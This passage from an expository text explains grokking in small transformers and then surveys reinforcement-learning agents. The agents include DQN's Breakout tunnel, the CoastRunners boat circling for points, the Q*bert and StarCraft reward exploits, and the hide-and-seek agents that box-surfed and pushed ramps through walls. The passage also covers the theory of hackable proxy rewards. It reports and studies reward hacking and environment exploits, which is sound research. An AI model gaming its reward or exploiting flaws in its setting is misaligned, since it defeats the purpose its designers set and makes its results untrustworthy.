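A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also removed parts of the calculation and measured how the loss changed. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harming performance. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas using sines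 and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. The remaining 79 neurons did not fit such formulas as well, so the account does not fully explain every neuron, but it covers nearly everything that affects the answers.

### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could check how much of it was already present in earlier saved copies of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and removing five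 would barely affect them.

For about 1,400 steps the network only memorised. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was building the algorithm even though its test accuracy did not improve. Test accuracy jumped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, which had been masking an algorithm that already worked.

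*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. For example, they could not have computed restricted loss at step 5,000 without knowing which five frequencies the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

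### Clocks and pizzas

Another network with the same accuracy may do the sum differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that transformers with a very similar structure often use a method it calls the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 3 and 6 lies at 231.4 degrees from the centre. The midpoint between 4 and 5, which have the same sum, lies in the same direction, so the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint gives the answer. Opposite slices share an answer. For example, 1 + 1 has the same answer as 3 + 6, and its midpoint lies at 51.4 degrees. The drawback is that the signal is weak when the two points are almost opposite each other. The midpoint between 3 and 6 is only 0.22 of the radius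 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 4 and 5.

The algorithm a network learns switches abruptly between the two as researchers vary the network's width or attention strength, and many networks contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm side by side. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both algorithms as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In a Pizza network trained modulo 59, for example, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond to the numbers four above and four below it. This group of neurons narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other frequencies rule out other candidates until one is left. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on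 how detailed the description is.

### Why the delay is so long

None of this explains why the generalising algorithm takes thousands of steps to replace memorisation. Most theories of the delay start from the norm of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that training loss plotted against this norm looks like an L, and test loss like a U. A network with large weights can fit the training data perfectly, but test loss is low only in a middle range of norms, which the network may take a long time to reach. The three researchers used this finding to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in networks trained on arithmetic.

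In 2023 Varma and colleagues proposed a reason why weight decay would favour the general solution. Memorising needs larger weights with every additional example, but a general rule does not. If so, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when training continues on too few examples, and it should generalise only in part when the number of examples is close to the point where both solutions need equally large weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed both effects, known as ungrokking and semi-grokking. Confirming these predictions is stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting delays that had already been observed.

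Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the idea into a formula. Let V₁ be the squared norm of the weights when the network has memorised the training data, and V₂ the squared norm after it has generalised. Once the training loss is close to zero, its gradient nearly vanishes, and weight decay is the main force left. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Shrinkage of this kind is exponential, so

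delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · ln(V₁/V₂)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999 and the squared norm by about 0.998. In their networks for addition modulo 53, the squared norm fell from 5,366 to 188, which should take ln(28.5)/0.002, or about 1,680 steps, and the average delay was 2,086. In the networks for addition modulo 127, it fell only from 3,207 to 428, which should take about 1,000 steps, and the delay was 585. The formula correctly predicts a longer delay for modulo 53 than for modulo 127. Over 49 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured delays, but the measured delays varied about twice as much as the predicted ones.

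Varying the weight decay gave similar results. At λ = 0.01 or below, no network generalised within 15,000 steps. All 40 networks with λ between 0.1 and 1 did, after an average of 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 and 2,100 at λ = 1. At λ = 5 none did, because the decay kept the weights too small. The theory does not easily explain the results at λ = 2, where three of ten networks generalised after more than 40,000 steps, although the average norm was practically the same before and after. Unless those three had also memorised very late, something other than the time the norm took to shrink was delaying generalisation.

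The theory also implies that generalisation can be delayed only if V₁ is larger than V₂. Truong and colleagues tested this with sparse parity. The input is a string of 20, 30 or 40 bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in three fixed positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions count. In all 15 runs, the final squared norm was 1.6 to 2 times its value at memorisation, and generalisation did not lag behind memorisation. With 40 bits, test accuracy reached its threshold slightly before training accuracy did.

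That agrees with the prediction, but it is a fairly weak test. The norms came from the same runs as the delays, so the theory did not predict the absence of a delay from the task alone. The experiment also used a plain network without attention instead of the transformer, and it used plenty of data. Nanda and colleagues had already found that enough data removes the delay in modular addition. Other researchers have seen grokking in sparse parity, so the task alone does not explain its absence here.

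### The argument from attention

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, accept that the norm matters but deny that it is enough. The attention layer gives every position in the input a share of a fixed total, and later layers see only the weighted average. Suppose the position that holds a has a share of α. Two inputs that differ only in a then look almost alike when α is small, with a distance of at most αΔ between them, where Δ is a constant of the network. If the later layers can stretch distances by a factor of at most L, and need a gap of at least c to give two different answers, then LαΔ ≥ c, and so

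α ≥ c/(LΔ)

Keeping the weights small limits L, so a network with weights of the right size will still fail if its attention to a or b is too weak.

On this account, the delay arises because the later layers memorise the training data before the attention layer has learned which parts of the input to attend to. The loss is then almost zero, so hardly any gradient reaches the attention layer. Weight decay has to weaken the memorised answers until the loss rises a little and the attention layer can start learning again. That wait is also proportional to 1/λ, so Truong and colleagues' experiments varying the weight decay cannot distinguish between the two theories.

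Hidajat and colleagues therefore controlled the norm and the attention separately in networks trained on addition modulo 113. When they held the norm of the later layers at a suitable value but forced attention onto the uninformative symbols, test accuracy stayed at chance. This is unsurprising, since the network had no access to the numbers it was meant to add. When they fixed attention on a and b but left the norm uncontrolled, the network improved but did not become perfect. When they controlled the norm and also fixed attention on a and b, it generalised fully. A more telling result came from a penalty that pulled attention towards a and b. It made the network generalise sooner, and the delay shrank roughly in proportion as the penalty grew.

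Attention can cause a delay, but grokking does not need it. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained transformers and plain networks on addition modulo 97. The plain networks have no attention and add the embeddings of the two input numbers at the start. They still grokked, with an average delay of 45,600 steps, compared with 50,800 for the transformers. Manir and Rupa used a different optimiser and different weight decay for each type, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes.

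The norm theory also has problems. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm at a chosen value throughout training, and the networks still grokked, though the value affected how long they took. The norm therefore influences the speed of grokking, but it does not have to drop below a fixed threshold before a network generalises. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion to the paper on the norm-separation law, compared networks with matched norms and found a different immediate precursor to generalisation: the network's internal activity became concentrated in fewer directions. The theory also assumes weight decay, which Power and colleagues had switched off in the run that took a million steps. Truong and colleagues say that grokking without weight decay may need a separate explanation.

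The most plausible explanation is that memorising removes most of the pressure to learn anything else, and the remaining pressure acts slowly. That remaining pressure usually comes from weight decay, and in a transformer, poor attention can be one of the obstacles it has to overcome. Truong and colleagues go too far in claiming that only the norm ratio and the rate of shrinkage determine the delay.

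### What "explained" means here

Nanda and colleagues can write down the algorithm, point to the weights that carry it out, and say what happens when part of it is missing. That is about as complete as explanations of neural networks get. Predicting when a network will grok is harder. At the moment a network memorises its training data, Truong and colleagues can estimate how long it will take to generalise with an average error of 35 per cent, after calibrating their method on the same kind of task. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) reports that running the same training in a different floating-point environment, which changes how the computer rounds numbers, changes whether the network groks in 16 to 19 per cent of runs. The share of networks that grok stays about the same, so a theory can aim to predict that share but not whether a particular run will grok.

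Nanda and colleagues could work out the mechanism partly because the network was tiny, though the analysis still took a lot of manual work. They could recognise the cosines because mathematicians already understood modular addition as rotation. The whole task also fits into a table, so they could check the network on every possible input.

A complete table also lets researchers calculate exactly how far grokking can extend. Grokking can fill in gaps among familiar symbols, but it doesn't teach a network what unfamiliar ones stand for. Ootani trained transformers on addition tables for ten digits, leaving out between zero and three entire rows. When a row is missing, the training data don't show what its symbol stands for as the first number, so no learner can do better than guess in that row. The best achievable accuracy on the test entries was 71 per cent with one row missing and 14 per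 cent with three. None of the 144 runs, which used networks of 12,000, one million and 50 million parameters, significantly exceeded its limit.

When researchers don't know what mechanism to look for, a grokking curve can mislead them. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on invented facts that the transformers had to combine in pairs, just as knowing that Barack's wife is Michelle and when Michelle was born tells you when Barack's wife was born. In one network, the linking entity ("Michelle") appeared in the middle layers before the network could answer questions about unfamiliar pairs. Another network, trained on altered data, showed the same late rise in test accuracy, but without the linking entity. It did well on the original test but then failed to combine new facts with old ones. The researchers could tell the two networks apart because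 they had invented the facts and knew which entity to look for.

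## Atari and other game agents: the Breakout tunnel and unintended ways to score

Researchers can't test a game-playing network on every possible input, as they can with a network that does modular addition, because there are too many possible screens. Most of what people believe about these networks comes from watching them play, and a smaller part comes from altering a game to see whether they can still play it.

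### The deep Q-network

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They called their method a deep Q-network, or DQN. They trained a separate network on each game, using the same network design and settings for all seven. Each network received the screen image, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions, but no explanation of what a ball or a paddle was.

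The input is four recent frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The output is one number for each joystick action. This number, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except when it moves at random to explore.

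Nobody has a list of correct values for the network to learn from. Training relies instead on a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. If the values are right, the value of an action equals its immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The network therefore trains towards the target

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and its loss is (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose that the network values a move to the left at 2. The move earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so gradient descent raises the value of the move a little. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from the moment of scoring to the earlier moves that led there.

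Theory gave little reason to expect this to work. Earlier research had shown that Q-learning with a nonlinear network can diverge, meaning that its estimates never settle, and most researchers had moved to linear methods with better guarantees. Successive screens are also very similar, which makes learning from them in order inefficient and unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore used experience replay, storing the last million frames and training on random samples of them. They had no proof that training would converge, but it never diverged in their experiments.

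The table gives their average scores. The human scores come from an expert player after about two hours on each game. In the last column, 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the human score.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
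| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues put the weak results on the last three games down to the need for strategies that extend over a long time.

In 2015 DeepMind published results for its DQN agent on 49 Atari games in *Nature*. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) summarised them for a wider audience. DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games, and on more than half it reached over 75 per cent of the level of a professional games tester. Its performance fell severely without experience replay.

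DeepMind's training method worked across many games, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well. The results therefore showed that one method could produce 49 specialized networks, which is a weaker kind of generality than one network that can play all 49 games.

### The tunnel

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, earning points for each brick the ball destroys. DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it, knocking out many bricks without returning to the paddle. Kumaran and Hassabis called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". The tunnel looks far-sighted because a person who dug it would probably have noticed that the back of the wall is a good place for the ball, and worked out how to get it there.

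*Graying the black box* (2016) analyzes a DQN's internal activity while it played Breakout. The activity fell into clusters, some of which corresponded to digging a tunnel on the left side. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. The network's value estimates rose as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel, and peaked when the ball could get through.

So the network did anticipate the reward, but the Bellman update produces rising values along any path that regularly leads to points, whether or not the network represents anything like a tunnel. The agent also gives up little reward by digging, since every brick it breaks on the way earns points. Discounting makes the strategy more attractive because the trapped ball scores many points in a short time, so an agent can prefer it without looking very far ahead.

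A much cruder search also found the tunnel. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained Atari players with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. It makes 798 copies of a network with randomly altered parameters, has each copy play a game, averages the parameters of the best 50 with more weight on the higher scores, and repeats. It does not estimate the value of individual moves. Its best Breakout player made a hole on one side and shot the ball through it, but the same network often lost quickly with only a few points when the game began slightly differently.

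### Tests of the tunnel

If a Breakout agent has a concept of a tunnel, it should be able to use one anywhere in the wall. Several groups have tested this or something similar, mostly on agents other than DQN.

The most direct test comes from *ToyBox* (2018), which describes a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set up any position. The paper reports tests in which trained agents played on boards where a tunnel was complete except for one brick, repeated for different bricks. An agent that exploits tunnels should aim for the remaining brick, but these agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. One agent, trained for 10 million steps with a method called PPO, preferred the right side of the screen, and another, trained for 50 million steps, preferred the centre column. The agents had learned where to send the ball on the usual board and did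 not adjust when the best target changed.

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, altered the game itself. They compared their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans with them, with A3C, a later DeepMind method whose network outputs both action probabilities and a value for the state. Both trained on ordinary versions of Breakout and then played the altered ones without further training. One version of A3C saw only the image, and the other also received information about objects, as the rule-learning system did.

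| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Extra wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

These results don't show how far A3C's score fell, because Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on the standard game. They trained it on only 200,000 frames, compared with 10 million for DQN in 2013, so it may have played poorly to begin with. Another of their experiments offers a fairer comparison, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of six colours earned a point, bricks of two colours lost a point, and the colours were mixed at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The rule-learning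 system aimed for the good side and averaged 5.77 points. A3C favoured neither side and averaged −3.80 from the image alone and 1.55 with the extra information.

Other researchers tried to understand the agents with saliency maps. To make a typical map, they blur one small region of the screen at a time and mark where blurring changes the network's output most. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports that the tunnel site lit up suddenly in such maps and stayed lit until the tunnel was finished, as if the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

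In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this kind of interpretation on an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The tunnel in the wall was highly salient, which seems to support the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. They then shifted the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the salience should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. Mirroring the wall, ball and paddle together did not preserve the salience pattern either.

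This could mean that the agent has no general idea of a tunnel, or that saliency maps are a bad way to find out. The same researchers' work on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, suggests that the maps are unreliable. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. When the researchers replaced it with false scores, the agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the type of false score, but the maps hardly changed. The agent's play evidently depended on the displayed score, which should not have mattered, and the maps did not show how. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

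Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of agents, including DQN, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They changed Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. They mostly made the games easier, so that added difficulty couldn't explain an agent's failure. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields by one to three pixels.

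In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position reveals roughly how high the ball is, and agents learned to rely on it. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agents played worse, although the ball was as visible as before. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have thought the agent was watching the game sensibly.

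About 130 people also played 15 of the games for a short time and then tried the altered versions. They did better on the altered versions of 13 games, slightly worse on one, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. The agents lost much of their score on most of the 15. Even the most robust type, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on ten. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Blüml and colleagues picked alterations on which most of the agents were already known to do badly. On a wider set of alterations, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of human experts. Still, the agent that failed to cross an empty road probably did not understand the task of crossing it.

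The results favour the opaque-optimisation reading for most of these agents, but none of the tests shows what the original DQN would have done if someone had moved its tunnel. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines a test that would go further. Researchers would look inside a Breakout network for a representation of the bricks it will remove over the next ten hits, check whether this plan forms before the agent acts on it, and then alter the plan to see whether the agent drills somewhere else. The paper uses Breakout only as a hypothetical example, so whether such an agent plans its tunnel is still unknown.

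### Points without progress

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI had a less welcome surprise than the tunnel with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used the game to measure how well their agents could race, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

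In Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing their colours. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' evolution strategy found two unusual ways to play. In one, the agent lured an enemy into following it off the edge instead of completing the level. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep doing this. In the other, the agent finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game did not move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million.

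That score came from a bug, and reaching it required fairly exact conditions. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 trials, which differed only in a short random delay at the start. Its average over all 30 was about 263,000. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged only about 16,700 and 5,100, so the high score also depended on a lucky training run.

The remaining cases did not depend on bugs. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. Agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recharge. The agents learned to stop short of killing Protoss units, wait for their shields to recharge, and shoot them again.

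NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the depths and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually reward the game's score instead. At a competition in 2021, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Dharna and colleagues also mention agents that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a game and so appeared to succeed. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees creatures as other creatures, so something the player is supposed to find can appear on the screen without being there.

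To make an agent explore Pokémon Red, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded it for reaching screens that differed enough from any it had seen before. The agent soon left the starting room, but it stopped outside near some water and flowers. Both were animated, and people were walking about, so the picture kept changing and the agent kept earning rewards without going anywhere. Whidden then required a larger difference between screens, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

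In these cases people could see what had gone wrong as soon as they watched the agent play. They didn't know what the networks computed, but they could explain the behaviour from the reward well enough to suggest a repair. The tunnel is harder to explain this way, because tunnelling would have raised the score whether the agent understood the wall or had merely acquired a useful habit.

### Why a loop can win

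It may seem that a designer could stop a boat from circling simply by making the prize for finishing large enough. Some invented numbers show why this is less simple than it sounds. Suppose that the boat can circle for ever and hits a target worth 1 point every 10 steps. Alternatively, it can finish the race after 200 steps and receive a single bonus B. To keep the sums short, ignore any targets on the way to the finish. The discounted returns are

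circling: γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰)

finishing: γ²⁰⁰ · B

| Discount factor γ | Circling | Finishing, B = 50 | Finishing, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 6.70 | 13.40 |
| 0.999 | 99.45 | 40.93 | 81.86 |

With a bonus of 50, circling is better for all three values of γ. With a bonus of 100, finishing is better only for γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the distant finish so heavily that the bonus hardly counts. Raising γ to 0.999 makes circling better again, because the agent then gives so much weight to the future that an endless supply of single points is worth more than the bonus.

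Some training methods also change the rewards. To keep training stable across games with very different scores, Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. Under that rule a bonus of 100 would count as 1. With γ = 0.99, finishing would then be worth 0.13 and circling 9.46, so even a larger bonus would not get the boat to the finish. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and found that their agents concentrated on the largest ones, sometimes neglecting the main aim of the game.

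### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Krakovna and colleagues treat the CoastRunners targets as reward shaping that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, meaning that it lacked the safe form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the introduction. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the proof for this form in 1999. The reason why it is safe becomes clear from adding up the bonuses over n steps, discounting each one:

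[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the sum depends only on the first and last states. If the boat returns to its starting point, the sum is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is zero without discounting and slightly negative with discounting if Φ is positive. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the boat circles through three places where Φ is 10, 12 and 11, the bonuses are 1.88, −1.11 and −1.10, and their discounted sum is −0.30.

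Over an endless run, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the total becomes −Φ(s₀) if Φ is bounded. For a race that ends, the total is the same if the designer sets Φ to zero at the end. This total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

The formula also suggests ways to fix some of the loops. If Φ is the number of targets currently down and there is no discounting, the boat earns a point for knocking over a target and loses it when the target reappears. Likewise, the StarCraft designers could have subtracted points whenever an enemy's shield recovered. In both cases, the original reward added points for progress but didn't subtract them when the progress was undone.

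But potential-based shaping only preserves the best policy for the reward it is added to. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, the best policy is still to circle in the lagoon, whatever potential-based bonus the designer adds. The designer first needs a main reward that represents winning the race.

### How good a proxy has to be

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied whether a proxy reward can leave out some details of the true reward without ever rewarding a worse policy more. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy return never lowers the true return.

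Their main theorem covers all policies, including those that act partly at random. It shows that two rewards are unhackable over this set only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value, so a proxy that merely simplifies the true reward can be hacked.

An invented race shows why random behaviour makes such a difference. Winning is truly worth 10, finishing last 5 and not finishing 0. The proxy scores a win as 10 and anything else as 0, so it treats finishing last and not finishing as equal, but it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A careful boat that always finishes last has a true value of 5 and a proxy value of 0. A reckless boat that wins one race in ten and sinks in the others averages 1 on both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the reckless boat higher, although the careful one is truly better.

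The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best according to the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if there are finitely many policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies always exist, though they are easy to miss. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

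The theorem doesn't imply that training on a proxy usually goes wrong. Some of the policy pairs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order involve policies that training would never find, and the definition treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that in practice developers have usually managed to avoid reward hacking with some care. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Because the theorem rules out a general guarantee, designers have to limit which policies the agent can reach, limit how hard it optimises, or check the result.

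### The tunnel and the lagoon

The same kind of training produced the Breakout tunnel and the boat's loop in the lagoon, though people admire the first and laugh at the second. In each case, an agent found a place where points come quickly and learned to get there. The tunnel even demands less of the agent in one respect, because the paddle has nothing to do while the ball bounces around behind the wall, whereas the boat has to time every turn to meet the targets as they reappear.

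Whether a strategy counts as a discovery or a loophole depends on what people wanted. Breakout players want to clear the wall and score points, and the tunnel does both. If someone had built the game to train quick reactions, the tunnel would be a loophole, and the designer would probably close it. If OpenAI had only wanted a high score in CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would have been a discovery. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about research on learning algorithms. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward should see a loophole as a good sign, while someone who needs the task done should see the same behaviour as a failure.

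So whether people admire or ridicule an agent's behavior isn't a good guide to how much it understands. A more informative test would be to stop the targets in the lagoon from reappearing, without retraining the agent, and see whether the boat heads for the finish or keeps circling.

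## Hide-and-seek and other agents that exploited flaws in their simulators

The boat that circled in the CoastRunners lagoon obeyed the game's rules but exploited a flawed score. In other experiments, the score fairly measured what the designers wanted, but the simulator allowed behavior they had not intended. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-documented example, a game of hide-and-seek built at OpenAI. The researchers also tested whether the agents could use their skills outside the game, which few others studying such agents have done.

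### The rules

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move during the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and neither team scores during that time. On each later step, the hiders get 1 point if all of them are hidden and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The hiders' total over the remaining 144 steps can therefore range from −144 to 144. Agents are also penalized for going too far outside the arena, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

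All the agents use the same network, with 1.6 million parameters, though each acts on its own observations. They train by self-play.

### Six stages

The agents went through six stages. The first five counts below come from Baker and colleagues, and the last from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | Episodes since the start | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
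| Running and chasing | Early in training | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them |
| Forts | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramps | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort |
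| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each advance changed which actions helped the other team. Suppose the hiders have shut themselves in a fort. Seekers that can only chase will see nobody and score −144. If a seeker happens to push a ramp against the fort and gets in after 60 of the 144 steps, the seekers score −60 + 84 = 24, so training makes that behaviour more likely. Before the hiders built forts, the seekers had no use for ramps because they could reach the hiders on foot. Once the seekers can use ramps, a fort is no longer enough, and the hiders gain by removing the ramps first. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that the agents create for one another.

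Not every setup produced the full series of stages. Training reached only four stages when the arena had no walls, and only two when each team also had just one agent. Hiders then carried boxes as shields instead of building forts. By one of the paper's measurements, the standard setup took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence, while runs that used much smaller batches of data for each update never reached it.

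The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four stages surprised them, but box surfing did. A variant of the game in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers also surprised them. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

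### Box surfing and vanishing ramps

After the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, the seekers could no longer move them to the fort, but they could still climb them. The seekers learned to drag a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the fort.

A real person standing on a crate can't move it along by pulling on it, because the crate pulls back just as hard. Something outside, such as the ground, has to provide the push. In the simulator, the movement action applies a force directly to the agent, whether or not the agent is on the ground. If the agent is also gripping the box under it, the box moves too. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but by Baker and colleagues' description, the cause was that the designers had made agents move using a force that no real hider or seeker could produce.

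The hiders could stop the surfing by locking every box, but small teams often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence.

The hiders also found flaws. Dharna and colleagues recount that in early versions the arena had no boundary, so the hiders grabbed a movable wall and ran backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added walls around the arena and the penalty for leaving it. Later the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the precise angle where the simulator failed to keep solid objects apart. The ramp went through the wall, and the seekers could not get it back.

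Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six strategies that demonstrate growing sophistication, but they also list it among the exploits that better environments should prevent. As with the Breakout tunnel, whether it counts as a skill or an exploit depends on what people wanted from the experiment. Surfing took 380 million episodes to appear, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' warning that a stronger search may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

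### Could the agents use their skills elsewhere?

The hide-and-seek agents built forts and climbed ramps, so they seemed to know something about boxes, walls and lines of sight. To test whether they had learned anything reusable, Baker and colleagues designed five single-agent tasks with the same actions and kinds of object as hide-and-seek.

The researchers compared networks from hide-and-seek with a network that started from random parameters and with one that had first trained on count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The reward was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visits so far, so a state was worth 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth. The exploration baseline shows whether hide-and-seek teaches an agent more than it would learn by moving things around for novelty.

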